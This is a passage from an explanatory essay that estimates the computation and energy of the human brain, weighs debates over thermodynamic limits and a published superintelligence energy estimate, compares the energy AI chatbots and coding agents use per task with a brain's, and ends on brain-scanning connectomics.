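| 10¹³ | Low end of the mechanistic range | One hundredth of a chip | 7 W |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 1 | 700 W |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the mechanistic range | 100 | 70 kW |
| 10²¹ | Under 10% chance that more is needed | 1 million | 700 MW |

Real machines would need more than this, because they also have to store and move data. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell 2022), an online essay, estimates that a single graphics chip of 2021 could perform a brain's operations but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. A brain-sized network has about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths. Fetching all of them from memory three centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times per second would take 300 kW. A brain avoids this because each synapse stores its own connection strength. A thousand chips could hold the network and run a thousand copies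 of it at once. The copies would share the same memory, but each would still use far more energy than a brain does.

Carlsmith's probabilities are personal judgements. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. Other compilations give higher figures. AI Impacts, for instance, found a median of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s among published estimates, according to Sandberg. Even if we knew the correct figure, we would not know how hard it is to create the software. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once, and Carlsmith does not address that problem.

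### Where the brain's energy goes

The brain draws its 20 W from glucose. Its cells convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, and lose about half the energy doing so. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that 9.6 W remains usable in the whole brain, of which 4.4 W goes to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how the human cortex spends its energy by scaling up detailed measurements from rats:

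| Use | Share of the cortex's energy |
|---|---|
| Keeping neurons at their resting voltage | 28% |
| Keeping glia (supporting cells) at their resting voltage | 10% |
| Restoring the balance of ions after spikes | 13% |
| Releasing and recycling chemical messengers | Under 2% |
| Work unrelated to signalling, such as transport within cells | The remainder, nearly half |

Neurons have to pump charged atoms (ions) across their membranes continually to maintain the voltage that keeps them ready to fire. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) puts the share of the brain's energy used for this at no less than half.

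Lennie found that a single spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including its effects on the neurons that receive it. Each molecule supplies 0.4 electronvolts (6.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules), so a spike uses 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, about 50 billion times the Landauer limit for one bit. Just over half of this energy powers the electrical responses at receiving synapses, and a third is used to send the spike along the axon.

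The energy left over for spikes allows the average cortical neuron to fire only 0.16 times per second. If a strong signal consists of ten spikes within a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send such a signal at any moment. Lennie then changed all his main assumptions so that spikes would use less energy, and the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second. Both rates fall within the range Carlsmith assumed.

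Quanta gives a much higher average of four spikes per second, which would multiply the number of spikes arriving at synapses by 4 to 40. But it also reports that an arriving spike triggers a synapse to release its chemicals only about 20% of the time. A synapse would then pass on about 0.8 signals per second, which is within Carlsmith's range. Lennie thinks recordings exaggerate spontaneous activity, at least in the visual cortex, because active neurons are easier to find.

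The brain's energy use can also be divided into computation and communication. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, count the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs as computation and the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere as communication. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use, but these combine to predict synapse number*, gives 0.1 W for computation in the cortex and 3.5 W for long-distance communication. The imbalance can be even larger in chips. According to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

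Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues reviewed brain-scanning studies of glucose use and blood flow, and concluded that demanding tasks use only 5% more energy than rest, Quanta Magazine reports. For a 20 W brain, that is 1 W. The extra activity relies on neurons that the other 19 W keeps alive and ready, so the finding doesn't mean that a machine could do a person's thinking on 1 W. Some of the 19 W supports tasks a machine without a body wouldn't have, such as regulating temperature and heart rate. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault believes that managing the body uses most of the brain's energy, but nobody knows exactly how the brain divides the energy it uses at rest.

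Evolution seems to have favoured saving energy over sending as much information as possible. According to the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, neurons would transmit the most information per second by firing about 250 times per second, but they transmit the most per ATP molecule when they fire fewer than ten times per second. Real firing rates are in this lower range. This shows that brains are energy-efficient for something made of neurons, but a device made of something else might do the same work with much less energy.

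### The case that the brain is nearly as efficient as physics allows

Jacob Cannell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the future of AI, disagree about how close the brain's energy use is to the physical minimum. Yudkowsky claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, because it pumps thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of nerve fibre. Cannell answers that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. His three main arguments concern reliability, wiring and synapses.

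Cannell starts from the energy needed to store a bit reliably. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 eV. By Cannell's figures, if a computer uses only 0.02 eV to hold a bit, thermal noise makes it wrong 49% of the time. The error rate falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy and kT is the thermal energy per particle, so it is about 1% at 0.1 eV and around 10⁻¹⁷ at 1 eV. A computer that performs trillions of operations per second needs an error rate around that low, so Cannell takes about 1 eV per bit, some fifty times the Landauer limit, as the practical minimum for reliable switching.

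Cannell applies the same reasoning to wires. In an ordinary wire or an axon, a signal loses energy all along its path. He treats the wire as a row of tiny switches, each about a nanometre long because that is roughly the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Moving a bit then takes about 1 eV, or roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, per nanometre. This is about 100 femtojoules per millimetre, which he says fits measurements of real chips well. For the total length of the brain's wiring, at an average of 10 bits per second, he gets a minimum of about 1 W.

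The assumed rate of 10 bits per second is a weak point in this calculation. Lennie's figures imply about two million kilometres of axons and dendrites (a neuron's input branches) in the cortex alone, for which Cannell's method gives a minimum of 2 W. That is close to the 3.5 W that Levy and Calvert attribute to communication there. But at Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, a fibre could carry 10 bits per second only if each spike carried about 60 bits. If each spike carried one bit, the minimum would fall to about 0.03 W, and the cortex would be using about a hundred times that. At Quanta's four spikes per second, each spike would need to carry only 2.5 bits, and Cannell's figure would look reasonable.

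The third part of the argument concerns synapses. Cannell holds that a synapse does roughly what a connection in an artificial neural network does, multiplying an incoming signal by a stored strength. The synapse uses analog signals, whose size depends on the number of charged particles involved. That number varies at random, and with N particles the relative error is about 1/√N. To distinguish 256 levels, the precision of an 8-bit number, a synapse therefore needs roughly 256², or 65,000, particles, and Cannell uses 100,000. Even at the lowest useful voltage, one such multiplication takes about 6,000 eV, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them per second take 0.1 to 1 W.

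This result depends heavily on the assumed precision, because each additional bit quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cites measurements averaging about 5 bits in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Five bits would need only about 1,000 particles, some sixty times fewer than 8 bits. But he argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, and that experience with artificial networks suggests learning needs 5 to 8 bits.

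Cannell estimates that the wires and synapses together need at least 1 to 2 W, compared with the roughly 10 W available to the brain. He concedes that the brain may be a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a smaller computer, since shorter wires would use less energy.

### The reply

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 response by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, objects to each step. On reliability, it points out that a computer may need 1 eV to protect a bit from noise but could in principle recover nearly all of that energy afterwards. Erasing the bit only has to turn kT ln 2 of energy into heat, however reliable the bit is.

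On wiring, the reply points out that moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and even the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Light and superconducting wires already carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had dismissed both for the short connections inside a chip because light's wavelength is about a thousand times too long and superconductors need deep cooling. The reply answers that some superconductors work at liquid-nitrogen temperature and that such objections are about engineering, not thermodynamics.

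Computers also don't have to multiply with analog signals. According to the reply, the minimum energy for digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 eV, about a twenty-thousandth of Cannell's figure. This counts only the 16 bits of input that the computer discards. Under Ho and colleagues' assumptions, an ordinary digital circuit would switch 120 to 12,000 transistors for such an operation. If each switch lost 1 eV, the multiplication would take 120 to 12,000 eV and could lose its advantage over a synapse. If each lost only kT ln 2, the total would be at most about 220 eV, still well below 6,000 eV. Digital multiplication is therefore certain to use less energy than a synapse only in machines that recover most of their switching energy.

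In the discussion below the reply, Cannell accepted part of the criticism and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning irreversible computers such as today's chips. He had never denied that reversible computers could eventually be more efficient than a brain, but he doubted they would be practical, because they are sensitive to noise, need more space and have attracted few researchers.

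### What remains in dispute

The two sides still disagree about the physics of reliable erasure. Cannell argues that kT ln 2 applies only if the erasure takes unlimited time or fails half the time. He is right that erasing a bit quickly releases extra heat, but wrong about failure. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an attempt to reset it to 0 fails half the time. Afterwards it is still equally likely to be either, so the attempt has removed no information and needn't release any heat. An erasure that always works must release at least kT ln 2. Cannell's larger figure describes well the machines that dissipate the energy holding each bit, as nearly all present computers do.

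The other disagreement is about how much a synapse computes. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky asked how the brain could be within three orders of magnitude of the limit when each spike sends some 10,000 messenger molecules across a synapse and thousands of ions through the membrane, and the cell has to pump all of them back. Cannell replied that this would be wasteful if a synapse made only a yes-or-no decision. In his view, it also reads a stored value, multiplies by it and updates it, and a precise analog multiplication needs many particles. Yudkowsky was not satisfied that this explained the large numbers.

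By the 1/√N rule, 10,000 molecules give 6 to 7 bits of precision. Yudkowsky's objection therefore fails if a synapse needs that much precision and has to use analog signals, but holds if one bit would be enough or if a digital device could do the same job with less energy.

Estimates that count the bits neurons lose or produce make the brain look much less efficient. In Sandberg's mathematical model, a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per second, 10¹¹ neurons would erase 10¹¹ bits per second, which at the Landauer limit takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W. The brain uses about 11 orders of magnitude more power. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation produces 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. These results are compatible with Cannell's arithmetic because he counts the multiplications that go into a neuron's computation. Nobody has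 shown which count measures what matters for intelligence.

Sandberg also gives an example in which synapses look efficient. Simulating one patch of membrane with the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. With the correct Landauer limit, the brain's 20 W is enough for at most about 8 million erasures per second at each synapse, or about seven per FLOP of the simulation. An ideal irreversible computer that erased eight bits per FLOP would therefore need more than 20 W to run the model for every synapse. But a simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs only about a hundredth of the computation, and if it reproduces the behaviour that matters, most of the apparent efficiency disappears.

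Cannell's critics also question his argument that a smaller brain would run too hot. He calculates its temperature as if it could lose heat only by radiation. A commenter on the reply objects that blood cools a brain and a heat sink cools a chip by direct contact, and that liquid nitrogen could cool a future machine far more strongly. Cannell answers that halving a brain's radius would halve the length of its wires, and so at best halve the heat it produces, but would leave only a quarter of the surface to remove that heat. Colder coolant would help, although refrigeration also uses energy.

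### How much room is left above human level

Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency because it affects how much hardware could still improve after machines match human ability. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could then improve another millionfold. He thinks this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, and that an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. His two decades are optimistic. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled every 2.7 years, and at that rate a millionfold gain would take 54 years. If the brain is close to the limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it.

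To be a million times as energy-efficient as the brain, a machine would have to perform Cannell's 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second on a hundred-thousandth of a watt, or 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. That is about the minimum energy needed to erase three bits at body temperature. No conventional multiplier comes close to using so little, so Cannell is right that ordinary chips can't deliver such a gain if synapses do what he thinks they do. It would take a largely reversible machine, or software that needs far fewer operations than the brain performs.

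Ho and colleagues estimated a limit for conventional chips of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which allows a check that doesn't depend on Cannell's model of wires and synapses. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 3.4 W, about a sixth of the brain's power, which agrees with Cannell's conclusion. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, the best conventional chip would need only 0.03 W and would be nearly 600 times as efficient as the brain. If it takes 10¹⁷, the chip would need about 340 W, and conventional chips could never be as efficient as the brain. Uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s therefore matters more here than the dispute over 1 eV and kT ln 2. All three power figures leave out most of the energy for moving data.

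Even a perfectly efficient brain would not limit how much energy a machine could use. One commenter on the reply notes that our ancestors' food supply and the size of head that a woman can give birth to limited the human brain, but that neither limits a computer. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argues that a human-level machine could use a thousand times the brain's power and its electricity would still cost well below the minimum wage where he lives. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kW would cost $2 an hour. Byrnes expects chips to run short long before the electricity to run them.

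A machine could also use extra power to think faster. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, while chips run at about a billion cycles per second. Cannell estimates that a machine built like the brain and just as efficient would draw about 10 kW at a thousand times the brain's speed and 10 MW at a million times. It would use no more energy per thought than a person does. But at 10 MW, a brain-sized device would reach temperatures well above those at the surface of the sun, so the machine would have to be much larger to shed the heat. Cannell expects speed, rather than better energy efficiency or software, to be the most important advantage of digital minds.

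## Would a superintelligence need more energy than the world can supply?

Stiefel and Coggan made the strongest published case that it would, claiming in 2023 that a superintelligence running on current semiconductors would need between a thousand and a trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. They called this energy requirement a hard limit in their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, but a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier in the published paper. They do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that a machine made of large organic molecules might compute as efficiently as a brain.

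### The equation

Their equation multiplies four quantities:

power of a superintelligence = E × f × G × s

E is the power one human brain uses, which they put at 12 W. The inefficiency f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and they expect a superintelligence to be as far above people as people are above apes. They set G at 8 billion, the world's population, because they think a superintelligence would have to outdo humanity's combined intellect.

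The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates mouse brains in detail, down to some of the molecules. One simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kW and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, which raises the power to 2.7 GW. Stiefel and Coggan put the ratio of this figure to the brain's 12 W at 9 × 10⁸. They then multiplied by 30,000 to correct for the slow running, which gave f = 2.7 × 10¹³. The result for all of humanity is:

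12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

That is about a fiftieth of the total output of the sun. They also calculated a more optimistic case, in which the machine has to surpass only one person:

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W

Even this is about 800 times American generating capacity and nearly fifty times the rate at which humanity now uses energy.

### Checking the steps

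The paper contains a division error. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the stated ratio. Calculating from the simulation's energy use gives the same answer. Eight hours at 270 kW is 7.8 × 10⁹ joules, or 7.8 × 10¹³ joules when scaled up to a whole human brain. That simulates one second of activity, for which a real brain uses 12 joules. The inefficiency is therefore about 6.5 × 10¹², and the one-person result falls to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W. Even with this correction, the machine would need about 190 times American generating capacity.

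The correction for slow running is sound, because a simulation that takes eight hours to produce one second of thought would have to use eight hours' worth of energy every second to run at human speed. A slow machine would not need the correction, and on these figures three large power stations could run one simulated human brain at the slower speed.

The brain's power consumption cancels out of Stiefel and Coggan's estimate, because they divide by 12 W to find f and then multiply by 12 W in the equation. They give two reasons for thinking f is an underestimate. The first is that the brain spends some of its 12 W on upkeep rather than computing, but correcting for this wouldn't change the result. If the brain computed on 6 W, f would double and E would halve, so the superintelligence would need the same amount of power. The second is that the simulation leaves out learning, supporting cells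 and much of the chemistry inside neurons, and including these would raise the result.

They concede that an imitation without precise biological detail might be a thousand times more efficient, but say that this would only reduce the energy problem. In the one-person case, it would lower the published figure to 970 GW, which is below American generating capacity, and the corrected figure to about 230 GW, a fifth of that capacity. The country could power one such machine, though it would be very expensive. The energy problem remains only if the machine has to match billions of people.

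The number of people a superintelligence must match, G, depends on the forecast. Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with the best individual in each field, so G is 1. A forecast that one system will outthink humanity as a whole needs a larger G, but counting all 8 billion people is hard to justify even then, since most people's brains are busy with the same things, such as walking, talking and recognising faces. Stiefel and Coggan concede that ten people working together do not produce ten times the thought of one, but they still use 8 billion as a rough allowance for the fact that groups solve problems individuals can't.

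### Krauss's 10 terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had made a similar, shorter argument in *What, Me Worry?* (2015). He estimated that a computer with the processing and storage capacity of a human mind would draw more than 10 TW, about half of what humanity uses, while a brain draws 10 W. The ratio is 10¹², or about 40 doublings. He assumed that computers' efficiency doubles every three years and concluded that computers would need about 120 years to match the brain's.

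Krauss didn't state how many operations he thought a brain performs, so Sandberg worked backwards from 10 TW. The average computer then in use spent about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 TW would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Sandberg found only one published estimate of the brain's computing power near that figure, from an author who counted parts far smaller than neurons, possibly even single protein molecules. He pointed out that anyone who assumes a number of operations and converts it into energy can get "any answer you want". He had once used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s himself, to be on the safe side.

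The power needed also depended on the hardware. A graphics card on sale when Sandberg wrote used 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, the same 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second would have taken 16 GW, about 600 times less than Krauss's figure. Efficiency was also improving faster than Krauss assumed. Sandberg cited a doubling time of 1.57 years, which shortens the 120 years to 63. Nvidia's AI chips have since become about 150 times more efficient in ten years, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, although part of that gain comes from calculating with less precise numbers.

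Krauss's 120 years is the time until a computer matches the brain's efficiency, but a machine powered by the grid doesn't need to be that efficient. Even on his assumptions, ten doublings of efficiency, over 30 years, would reduce the power needed from 10 TW to 10 GW.

Sandberg's more important objection is that the energy needed to simulate neurons, which is what the estimate measures, sets no minimum for de novo AI, because a designed system can work directly on what neurons laboriously represent. Special-purpose hardware can save one or two orders of magnitude, on top of the two that Izhikevich's simpler neuron model saves. Artificial networks can also use operations, such as inverting a large matrix, that a brain can't carry out directly because each neuron has access only to local signals. Sandberg's early example was a program that took 85 minutes to learn from 1.6 billion snippets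 of text how to complete verbal analogies, a skill that children take years to learn. He admitted that such domains were small.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

In response to this objection, Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but maintain that it must do as much computation as the brain. They compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether an ox or a car pulls it. They reject "shortcuts" through clever programming because they consider clever algorithms too brittle to be truly intelligent.

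The comparison assumes that a mental task requires a fixed amount of work, which is the point in dispute. The work needed to move a cart against a given resistance can be calculated from physics, but nobody has found a corresponding quantity for mental tasks. For tasks people understand well, the amount of computation depends on the method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, while multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer in two operations.

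Similarly, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy used by the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's commercial chatbot, fell 33-fold in a year. The prompts and models changed over that year, and some of the saving came from keeping chips busier. But chips did not become anything like 33 times more efficient in that time, so much of the gain must have come from software, which means that an answer does not require a fixed amount of energy.

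Energy comparisons also depend on whether the computer is imitating the brain or the brain is imitating the computer. The Blue Brain simulation shows how inefficient a computer is at imitating a brain, but a person is just as inefficient at imitating a computer. Someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses 200 joules of brain energy, with which an H100 chip could do 280 trillion multiplications. Neither ratio describes how efficiently brains or computers do the work that suits them.

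Language allows a rough test of the claim. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a chatbot's response takes about 100 trillion operations. Stiefel and Coggan's figures, taken from Blue Brain, imply that a human brain performs the equivalent of 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. If equal results required equal computation, a person would produce the chatbot's answer in a quarter of a billionth of a second, which is far too short for a neuron to fire once.

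Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this test, because they exclude written text, chess and solving a maze as limited domains. They count only a machine that replicates the highest human abilities, including acting independently and adapting. In 2023 they pointed out that no AI could build even a footpath, which takes spatial planning and several tools. The full range of human abilities may take far more computation than any sample of them. But Stiefel and Coggan offer no evidence that it takes as much as a molecular simulation, and each ability that a machine acquires with little computation makes this less likely.

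### Rerunning the equation

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to substitute other values. Since the brain's power cancels out, the equation simplifies to:

power = (FLOP/s to match one brain ÷ FLOP per joule) × G × s

Carlsmith estimates that matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Today's AI chips reach 10¹³ FLOP per joule in low-precision arithmetic, so a machine matching one brain would use 100 W, and one with three times that capacity would use 300 W. Eight billion of the larger machines would use 2.4 TW, which is twice American generating capacity and about an eighth of the energy humanity uses.

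This is about three trillion times less than the published result. Correcting the division accounts for a factor of four. Better chips account for a factor of about 1,900, because the Blue Brain hardware performed only about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. The remaining factor of about 400 million comes from the number of operations, which therefore affects the result most. The following table uses the same chips throughout and varies only the computation needed to match one brain, over the range that Carlsmith considered.

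| FLOP/s to match one brain | One brain | Three times one brain | Three times 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 W | 3 W | 24 GW |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 W | 300 W | 2.4 TW |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 kW | 30 kW | 240 TW |
| 10²¹ | 100 MW | 300 MW | 2.4 million TW |

In every row of the table, the world could supply enough energy for a superintelligence that surpasses one person. Even in the last row, it would use less than a third of a large power station's output. The world could power one that surpasses all 8 billion people at once only in the upper rows. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that any reasonable assumptions lead to orders of magnitude more energy than an industrial nation uses. That is wrong for surpassing one person, and whether it holds for surpassing 8 billion depends on the operation count.

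The table is too favourable to machines, because it counts only arithmetic at a chip's rated efficiency. In Google's measurements, AI chips used 58% of the energy for a prompt. Ordinary processors and memory used 25%, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 10%, and cooling and other building loads 8%. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share of a data centre's power at under half. Chips also spend time waiting for data. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which tested 46 models on Nvidia hardware, found that differences in how fully the chips were used changed energy use three- to fivefold.

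Allowing for all this multiplies the figures by roughly five to ten. The 300 W machine then draws 1.5 to 3 kW, about as much as an electric kettle, and 8 billion of them would draw 12 to 24 TW, roughly as much as humanity now uses. Fetching data from memory could add more. Cannell's figure of 300 kW for a single brain-sized network would be a serious energy problem for 8 billion machines that all had different memories, but not for one superintelligence.

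### Measured energy per task

Energy figures for real AI systems provide a check that doesn't require guessing the brain's FLOP/s. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use per task. The estimates for a short chatbot answer differ by a factor of 100, mostly because they cover different models and count different parts of the system. But five independent estimates for large companies' standard chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8.

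Company figures for energy use per query are also close together. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) from OpenAI, 0.31 from Microsoft Research and 0.24 from Google, but warns that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what kinds of request these figures cover. OpenAI published no method for its figure. Some higher estimates assume that a chip answers one request at a time, but companies process many together. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that ignoring this and similar savings overstates energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

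The table compares Bahi's central values with the power used by a human brain (20 W) and a whole human body (about 100 W, or about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day).

| Task | Energy | Brain runs on this for | Body runs on this for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
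| One developer's coding agents for a day | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

A chatbot therefore uses less energy than a person's brain on any question that would take the person more than a minute. *More than MACs* (2025) puts the brain's energy use at about 6 joules per word for a person speaking at normal speed, and finds that language models on ordinary graphics chips use the same or less under favourable conditions. Bahi's central value is about 5 to 10 joules per word for a short answer. People write much more slowly than they talk, and at 500 words an hour the brain uses 144 joules per word, at least fourteen times as much as the chatbot.

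Another comparison favours machines more strongly. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* finds that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than human writers. But that study covers older systems, and emissions depend on the energy source as well as the amount used.

Coding agents are less efficient. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, calling a language model at each one. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use, according to Skeptical Science. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt. About 96% of the text the model processed was earlier material that it reread at every step. His average of 3 kWh a day would power six human brains or slightly more than one human body.

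These are the least certain figures in the table. Hausfather knew how much text the model had processed but had to estimate the energy it used, and his range for one prompt is 60 to 290 Wh. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) applies a similar method to Couch's own records. The estimate for a typical session was 41 Wh for Couch and about 600 Wh for Hausfather, largely because Hausfather gave his agents much bigger jobs.

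Neither recorded how long a person would have needed for the same work. If one of Hausfather's tasks would have taken a programmer an hour, the agent used seven or eight times as much energy as the programmer's brain would have. If it would have taken a full working day, the two would have used about the same amount. Failed attempts add to the agent's total, and an agent that succeeds half the time uses twice as much energy per finished task as one that always succeeds. The person who gives the instructions and checks the results also uses energy.

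Even the worst of these ratios is far below Stiefel and Coggan's. With the division corrected, their inefficiency implies that a computer would need 78 terawatt-hours to do what a human brain does in an hour. That is over two-fifths of the electricity that all American data centres used in 2023, according to a figure that Bahi cites. For an hour's programming, the equation overestimates the energy needed by about eleven orders of magnitude.

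Existing agents are not superintelligent, and energy per task has risen as systems have taken on harder work. One task for a coding agent uses about 440 times as much energy as a short answer. For today's agents, though, Bahi's figures imply that if each of the world's 8 billion people assigned ten tasks a day, the average load would be about 500 GW, or 2.5% of humanity's energy use.

### Sharing out the energy of training

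Bahi's and Google's figures leave out the energy used for training. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended AI's electricity use by saying "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He mentioned twenty years of food and, according to Gizmodo, the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived.

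A fair comparison that counts the energy used to train a language model should also count the food a person eats while growing up. At an adult's 100 W, twenty years of food comes to about 17.5 megawatt-hours. Spread over a working life of 80,000 hours, this adds some 220 Wh to every hour of work, more than twice what the body uses during that hour. Evolution and the growth of human knowledge should count for both sides or neither, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so inherit the results too.

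Ostrovsky estimates that training a leading model takes about 10²⁶ operations. At the rated efficiency of an H100 chip, this uses 20 gigawatt-hours, or about 100 gigawatt-hours after allowing a factor of five for idle chips, cooling and other losses. That equals the food energy of about 5,700 people from birth to age twenty. But each person has to learn from the beginning, while a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, so the training energy per task falls as the copies do more work. If the model answers a billion messages a day for a year, the training energy is 0.27 Wh per message, which nearly doubles the energy of a short answer. The total is consistent with Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh per message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the development energy.

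Dividing training energy equally among messages would assign as much to a one-line question as to a long programming task. A better method divides it in proportion to the computation each task uses. If development takes about as much energy as running the model, every figure in the table of tasks then doubles. The total for development should also include experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at each of the three AI companies for which she gives figures. But later models benefit from the same research, so part of its energy should count toward them.

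Developing a superintelligence may take more energy than running it. In a blog post on the energy requirements of a technological singularity, Sandberg observes that nobody knows how much computational search it would take to find a design that works. The search could take little energy if only a few good ideas are missing, but it could use far more than the finished machine if it requires trial and error on an enormous scale. Neither the brain's 20 W nor the energy used by today's AI tasks puts an upper limit on what the search might need.

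## What would it cost to scan a human brain?

Emulating a brain would first require its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal brain this way. Cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain range from $100 million to more than $20 billion, and a human brain is about 2,500 times larger by volume.

### How researchers make a connectome

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, to follow such structures, researchers want each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) to be 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. Ordinary light microscopes blur details that are less than about 250 nanometres apart.

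To scan an animal's brain, researchers first pump chemicals through it at the animal's death to fix the tissue in place. They then remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals such as osmium to make the cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each section. The fastest instruments scan with 91 electron beams at once. An advanced electron microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million.

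Expansion microscopy uses light instead. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. If the tissue grows sixteenfold in each direction, details that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. The microscopes are far cheaper, and antibodies can mark particular proteins in the same tissue. But the volume grows with the cube of the expansion. At twentyfold expansion, a mouse brain would fill about four litres and a human brain nearly 10,000 litres.

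Software next aligns the images and works out which voxels belong to the same neuron. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so a single mistake in every 10,000 images would break or misdirect it five times. People find and correct these mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading, but even a finished connectome contains errors. According to *Autoproof* (2025), nobody can check every part of such a large reconstruction, so teams proofread until the map reaches a chosen level of completeness.

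### What researchers have mapped so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after tracing its roughly 300 neurons by hand. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons. A newer map covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly, so researchers can trace circuits from the eyes to the legs, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The nerve cord is the insect equivalent of the spinal cord. The largest mapped samples of mammal brain tissue are about one cubic millimetre each.

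| Sample | Share of the brain | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) | All | About 300 | Traced by hand |
| Female fruit fly (2024) | All | 139,255 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | All | About 100,000 | Under way in 2025 |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS, 2025) | 0.2% | About 120,000 | About 1,700 axons |
| Human temporal cortex (2024) | 0.00007% | About 16,000 | 104 neurons |

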